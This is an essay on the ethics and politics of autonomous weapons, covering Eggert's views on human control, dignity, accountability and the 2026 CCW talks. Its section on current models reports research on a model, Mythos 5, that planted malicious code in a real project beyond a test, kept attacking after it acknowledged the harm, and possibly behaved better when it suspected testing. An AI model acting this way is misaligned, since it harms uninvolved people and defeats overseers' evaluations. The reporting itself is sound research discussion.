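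A fighter who is shelling a village without cause, by contrast, is liable to be killed, and so has no complaint about the killing itself. A complaint about being killed by a machine would need to rest on a separate right that liability does not remove. A plainly guilty murderer, for example, still has a right to a trial before a judge, and a coin toss would not be an acceptable substitute. But a judge examines the individual, and soldiers in combat rarely do. A gunner who shells a position from twenty kilometres away makes no judgement about any particular person there. Skerker and colleagues recognise this difficulty and ask whether objections to autonomous weapons apply equally to long-distance weapons that people guide. Their contract argument would give the fighter a complaint, but it relies on the moral equality of soldiers, which Eggert rejects.

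In their later interview with Schmidt Sciences, Eggert describes two ways to justify a separate right to a human decision. One appeals to its effects, such as accountability and the chance for people to speak up for themselves. The other holds that some decisions about people should fall to a fellow human because of the kind of being a person is. Eggert does not choose between them there.

The justification for a right to a human decision matters greatly in war. People being bombed can rarely argue with the bomber, so a justification based on the right's effects would have to rest mainly on accountability, and it would weaken if machines killed fewer innocent people. A justification based on what people are would cover combatants as well as civilians, since an unjust attacker is still a person. But then it is harder to say how much weight the right should have. Suppose human pilots would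 kill twelve civilians in a campaign and autonomous drones would kill ten. Insisting on pilots would mean two more deaths, and the civilians, if asked in advance, might well prefer the smaller risk. They could waive the right for that reason, but it doesn't follow that an enemy government may waive it for them.

Eggert adds that the person who decides should have "certain kinds of capacities". That makes it uncertain whether the right is to a *human* decision. If only the capacities matter, a decision by a machine that had them should also satisfy the right.

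### What current models can and cannot do

*Autonomised harming* is about narrow AI, meaning systems built for a specific task such as identifying targets. Eggert states that existing systems cannot assess whether a harm is right or wrong. General-purpose language models now routinely produce such assessments. They are not targeting software, but they are evidence of which parts of moral receptiveness a machine might have. Some opponents of autonomous weapons would regard this evidence as irrelevant. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that such weapons can never have the same duties as human soldiers, however much AI advances. Eggert's argument is more open to evidence because it depends on machines' capacities, although Eggert also describes machines as unable "by nature" to want to do right.

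The evidence is most favourable to machines on perceiving moral features. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models write checklists of what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should consider, and compared them with professional philosophers' checklists. Three leading models covered 83 to 89% of the philosophers' points. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, surrounded 1,000 short moral cases with irrelevant detail and found that eight models still picked out substantially the same moral features. Eggert could reply that listing a moral feature is not the same as perceiving it as moral, but then no test of what a machine can do could count against her claim about perception.

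A machine's ability to reason looks much less secure. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine leading models control over simulated decisions, such as whether to stop a chemical leak despite instructions to wait for a legal review. They then reworded each scenario without changing anything morally relevant. The rewording shifted how often a model chose a given action by as much as 99 percentage points, and no model was consistent across all three scenarios. This suggests that the models were not weighing reasons, just as a soldier would not be if his decision to fire depended on how the briefing was worded.

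An incident in July 2026 is relevant to caring. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project outside the test. No real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more information they added, the more often the model answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When they let it carry on with its task, it attacked in every run. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would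 cause harm.

The models could identify the harm, but this did not reliably affect what they did. We would expect the same from an agent that perceives moral features but does not care about them. However, people who care about morality also sometimes do things they know to be wrong, so this behaviour does not prove that the models do not care. Good behaviour would also be inconclusive, since a model might behave well because it suspects a test. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often in a larger set of simulations, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether this suspicion explained the improvement.

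Another result resembles the moral room. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The direct prohibition reduced attacks far more than information that the model would harm someone.

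## What human control over weapons can and cannot fix

If a machine can detect that it is about to harm someone and still attack, the obvious remedy is to keep a person in charge of it. Campaigners and many governments call this **meaningful human control**. In a 2016 memorandum to diplomats at the CCW, Human Rights Watch wrote that requiring human control "would resolve many of the moral and legal concerns" about fully autonomous weapons.

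Much of the academic debate about "meaningful human control" is over how to define it. In *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'*, Eggert (2024) first asks what control is for. Eggert takes three problems from a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions: machines might break the laws of war, killing by algorithm might violate human dignity, and there might be nobody responsible when a machine kills wrongfully. Eggert doesn't want to abandon human control, but thinks it does less to solve each problem than its supporters assume.

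Eggert uses "control" to mean direct, real-time control over decisions about life and death. An operator who approves each strike has this control, unlike someone who programs a drone, however carefully, and sends it off for the night.

### Obedience to which rules?

An operator can stop a malfunctioning drone before it fires on civilians, or call off a strike that would kill too many bystanders. But operators can only hold a weapon to the rules they apply, and in Eggert's view the laws of war permit a good deal of wrongful killing. In the invader's strike on the shell factory, a careful operator would check the target, judge that ten deaths were not excessive, and let the bomb fall, so the residents would be wrongfully killed even though human control had worked as intended.

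Eggert therefore broadens the worry to whether machines will follow whichever principles really apply to them, and nobody has settled what those principles are. If they resemble human rights law, the operator's job would include stopping some lawful attacks. An operator whose government has lied about the war would struggle to do that. Eggert's case for stricter rules relies on machines having no excuses, but human control again involves a person in the decision who may have one.

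Supporters of human control can reply that they never promised to make wars just, and that a safeguard against illegal killing is still worth having. This reply assumes that people obey the laws of war better than machines would. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law in Copenhagen, disputes that assumption. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Decades of psychological research show that bias, fear and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in combat.

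Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, proposes that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the state can show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. Heller thinks machines may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities, it may take decades or never happen.

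Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, call the belief that machines will do better "an article of faith". They trace two of Heller's accuracy figures, both about 95%, to companies' promotional material. One figure is for a product that spots concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Heller accepts that such claims deserve suspicion, but answers that human soldiers also make errors, and that the kind of error makes no difference to a civilian killed by it. He adds that no army can realistically expose recruits to the fear of death in training, and that machines don't need this preparation because they feel no fear.

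Neither side has battlefield data that would settle this, though Heller's test shows what data to look for. Heller has since gone further, concluding that campaigners' real objection is that machines will make better soldiers than humans, according to *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture at Stanford that January. If Heller is right, the compliance argument for control fails, but Eggert's objection to relying on the laws of war is unaffected.

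### Dignity and cruelty

Heyns argued in the 2013 report that machines should not have power over human life and death because they lack both morality and mortality. Heyns (2017) calls killings decided by machines "death by algorithm". Human Rights Watch similarly argues that letting a machine choose who dies denies people their dignity, because a machine, unlike a person in control, can understand neither the value of a life nor what its loss means.

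Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that autonomous weapons pose any special threat to dignity. The programmer decides that the weapon will attack enemy combatants, which is a human decision to kill. The machine only selects which combatant to hit, perhaps for reasons nobody can discover. But an artillery operator who fires at an enemy position doesn't choose which soldier dies either. Leveringhaus argues that if the shell doesn't violate that soldier's dignity, the machine doesn't either. He also doubts that human killers think much about the value of life. For example, NATO's bomber pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet, dropped their bombs on the coordinates they were given, and returned to base.

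Eggert replies that a pilot at 15,000 feet still has the *capacity* to grasp what killing means, whether or not they use it. Eggert also rejects the inference from human killing to machine killing. If soldiers already violate people's dignity, it follows only that there is "more than one type of dignity violation to worry about". Leveringhaus partly concedes this. He allows that the comparison with artillery could instead show that both kinds of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism.

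Human cruelty counts against the idea that human control protects dignity. Soldiers have committed terrible atrocities while fully in control of their weapons. A machine has no mercy, but it also has no anger or desire for revenge. Eggert imagines a sadist who understands what a life is worth and enjoys taking it for that reason. Putting the sadist in control of a drone would not protect its victims' dignity. So understanding the value of life is not enough, and Eggert suggests that defenders of human control really care about the capacity for fitting reactions such as guilt and regret.

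This version of the argument seems too strong, because it requires somebody to have been in control for regret to be fitting. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and rightly feels a regret that a bystander would not, though he could not have prevented the death. A commander whose autonomous drone kills a farmer could feel the same regret without any power to stop the drone in flight. It is also hard to see how regret after the event protects the dignity of the person who died.

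Leveringhaus objects that an autonomous weapon cannot refuse an order to kill, which is close to Shany and Shereshevsky's objection. Eggert illustrates Leveringhaus's point with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who broke protocol in 1983 by judging a warning of an American missile launch to be a false alarm. Leveringhaus too accepts that a large enough reduction in casualties could outweigh the loss of the ability to refuse. Eggert leaves unresolved a similar conflict within the idea of dignity, in which respect for human life seems to favour both a decision-maker who understands killing and a method that kills fewer people.

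### Punishment and compensation

Robert Sparrow set out the best-known version of the responsibility gap argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people who have surrendered, and nobody ordered or expected it. The programmers could not foresee everything the machine would do, and holding them responsible would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander did not control the machine's choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

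Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that responsibility is not the crucial question. They think regulators should decide how reliable a weapon has to be. If the weapon falls short of that standard, its makers are to blame, and if the standard was too lax, the regulators are. If a weapon meets a reasonable standard and still fails, there may be nobody to blame, as when a sound bridge collapses in a freak storm. Simpson and Müller accept such gaps in responsibility provided that the weapons distribute risk fairly, especially to civilians.

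Leveringhaus thinks Sparrow excuses commanders too easily. Commanders know an autonomous weapon may behave unexpectedly, and they choose to impose that risk on people near it. States can also pay when individuals cannot be held responsible. The United States compensated the families of Afghan civilians whom Staff Sergeant Robert Bales murdered, although he had left his base without permission and acted outside the chain of command.

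Eggert accepts for the sake of argument that the responsibility gap may be real and asks why it matters. Punishment requires a culpable person, but compensation does not, as in the case of the bombed town. A state may owe reparations for an unjust war long after the people who started it have died. Someone may also owe compensation because they caused a harm, belong to the group that caused it, or benefited from it. A responsibility gap therefore need not leave a victim's family without a claim, so the need for a responsible person is a weaker reason for human control than it seemed.

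Simpson's chapter in the same book argues that gaps in blame can arise even when a person makes the final decision, because a commander who uses AI to suggest plans may be unable to tell whether a surprising one is brilliant or disastrous. He compares such plans to a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled expert commentators, but many later thought it had won the game.

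### A hundred deaths or sixty

Eggert thinks being able to put wrongs right is valuable, and in the 2023 article on autonomised harming they ask what happens when this conflicts with reducing harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human crews would kill 100 innocent civilians in a campaign and someone could be held to account for every death, while autonomous weapons would kill 60 and nobody could be held to account for any of them.

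If the crews kill 100 people and the machines kill 60, choosing the crews means 40 more people die. That choice is justified only if a death no one can answer for is at least 1.67 times as bad as one someone can answer for (100 divided by 60). If the machines killed 99 people instead, the ratio would be only 1.01, and giving accountability even a modest weight could justify choosing the crews.

Eggert says that if the harms were equal, a world where people can put wrongs right would be better. But preferring more harm for the sake of accountability "would seem fetishistic". It would use people as a means of moral bookkeeping, and it would put accountability above people's rights, which are the only reason accountability matters. This clearly favours the 60 deaths. Eggert doesn't turn this into a general rule, and adds that the weight of accountability may vary from case to case.

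The distinction between punishment and compensation makes the choice easier. If the state compensates the families of the 60, only punishment is missing, and the chance to punish someone hardly seems worth 40 lives. But the example assumes that accountability has no effect on the number of deaths, and an army that never has to answer for its machines has less reason to keep that number at 60.

Another difficulty is that the 60 people killed by machines may not all be among the 100 whom humans would have killed. Perhaps 40 people would die either way, while machines would spare the other 60 and kill 20 who would otherwise have lived. Eggert raises this mainly about self-driving cars, which may kill bystanders whom human drivers would have missed. Machines would still kill fewer people overall, but no one could tell the 20 that machines had made them safer. Eggert does not say how much their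 complaint should count.

### Failing to stop the machine

A machine cannot do wrong, but Eggert proposes that when a person has control over it and should have stopped it from causing wrongful harm, that person's failure to do so is wrong.

A person wrongfully fails to intervene only if they had a duty to intervene and were able to do so. Suppose a drone marks a man as a fighter when he is plainly a farmer carrying a spade, and its operator needs eight seconds to study the picture and cancel the attack. If the drone waits thirty seconds before firing, an operator who does nothing has wrongfully let him die. If it fires after half a second, the operator could not have saved him and so has not wrongfully failed to intervene. But a thirty-second delay gives up the speed that made the weapon attractive, and could let a real fighter escape.

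Operators may also have enough time to press a button but too little to judge a target. Schwarz and Renic describe targeting systems in which people must approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. An operator working at that pace can formally reject any target, but may have no good way of telling which ones to reject. Eggert acknowledges that the proposal must explain when operators should intervene. That explanation would also have to cover how much information they receive.

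Launching the weapon may still have been wrong even if nobody could have intervened, just as it was wrong to release the attack dog in the park. Calling the commander's wrong an omission may even understate it, since many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it. The proposal works best for an operator who takes over a weapon already in flight, and less well for whoever decided to launch it.

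### Is a demand for control a demand for a ban?

If autonomous weapons by definition select and attack targets without human intervention, and control means intervening in those decisions, then no weapon can be both autonomous and under human control. Eggert concludes that arguments for meaningful human control are ultimately arguments for banning autonomous weapons, and that policymakers should directly address whether to ban them.

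A weapon that people supervise can be autonomous and still meet the demand for human control. The drone with the thirty-second delay, for example, selects and attacks targets by itself unless somebody stops it. Eggert's proposal about omissions requires a weapon like this, because the operator must be able to prevent harm that the machine would otherwise cause. The demand for control does rule out weapons that are too fast to supervise or that lose contact with their operators. In a footnote, Eggert notes that missile defence is the main exception to opposition to autonomy, because speed is essential there.

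Others think people can exercise control before they activate a weapon. Merel Ekelhof, in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), notes that people set a mission's objectives, specify how to select targets, estimate civilian harm and impose limits long before an attack. Control is spread across this process and doesn't require a direct link to the weapon. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argue in a 2022 comparison of official definitions that a weapon can operate independently and still be under the control of people who decide whether to deploy it and which tasks to give it.

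Eggert replies that controlling a weapon at one time does not ensure control over it later. A person might program a weapon on Monday to attack enemy combatants, but on Tuesday the weapon selects the individual target, and it may be unclear why. People don't worry about losing control of a kitchen knife because it does not act independently. Eggert also accuses Taddeo and Blanchard of making autonomy compatible with control by definition. The same complaint applies to Eggert, who defines control as something exercised in real time.

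Asking what control is for, as Eggert does at the start, is a better way to settle the dispute. Suppose a navy sends an autonomous weapon into an empty stretch of sea for twenty minutes, with orders to attack only warships. Those limits could protect civilians as well as a live operator would, and the officer who set them could answer for the decision to launch. But they would do little to satisfy someone who thinks dignity requires a person to consider each killing. Control before activation may be enough for some purposes but not others.

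### Control in the politics of 2026

The ambiguity of "meaningful human control" matters outside philosophy. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an April article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Holland Michel (2026) observes that some people take the phrase to mean a hand on the trigger, while others include an engineer writing targeting code years earlier. He also finds the phrase too passive, because a kill switch that nobody ever touches could satisfy it. He proposes "mindful" control, which would require an attentive person to make a deliberate judgement.

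Investigators could use this standard to ask whether an operator had paid attention or simply trusted the machine, which would help identify the omissions Eggert considers wrongful. But requiring control to be mindful doesn't solve the problem of speed. Holland Michel writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, so his standard also rules out weapons that leave no time for one.

The US Defense Department's directives of 2012 and 2023 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying what level was appropriate. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a departmental memo in January apparently removed that requirement. On 27 February the department rejected Anthropic's ban on using its AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed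 that the company be labelled a "supply chain risk", and the department signed a deal with OpenAI that permitted "any lawful use". If Eggert is right about the laws of war, lawfulness is too low a standard for such a contract.

The CCW states held their next review conference in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention makes decisions by consensus, so one country can block them.

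Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners called the mandate "watered-down".

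In her chapter, Eggert notes that states have to define autonomous weapons before they can ban them, and that powerful states with no interest in a ban have little interest in defining them clearly. Løvold expects governments that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention. They would not need Russian or American consent there, but neither country would have to join the resulting treaty.
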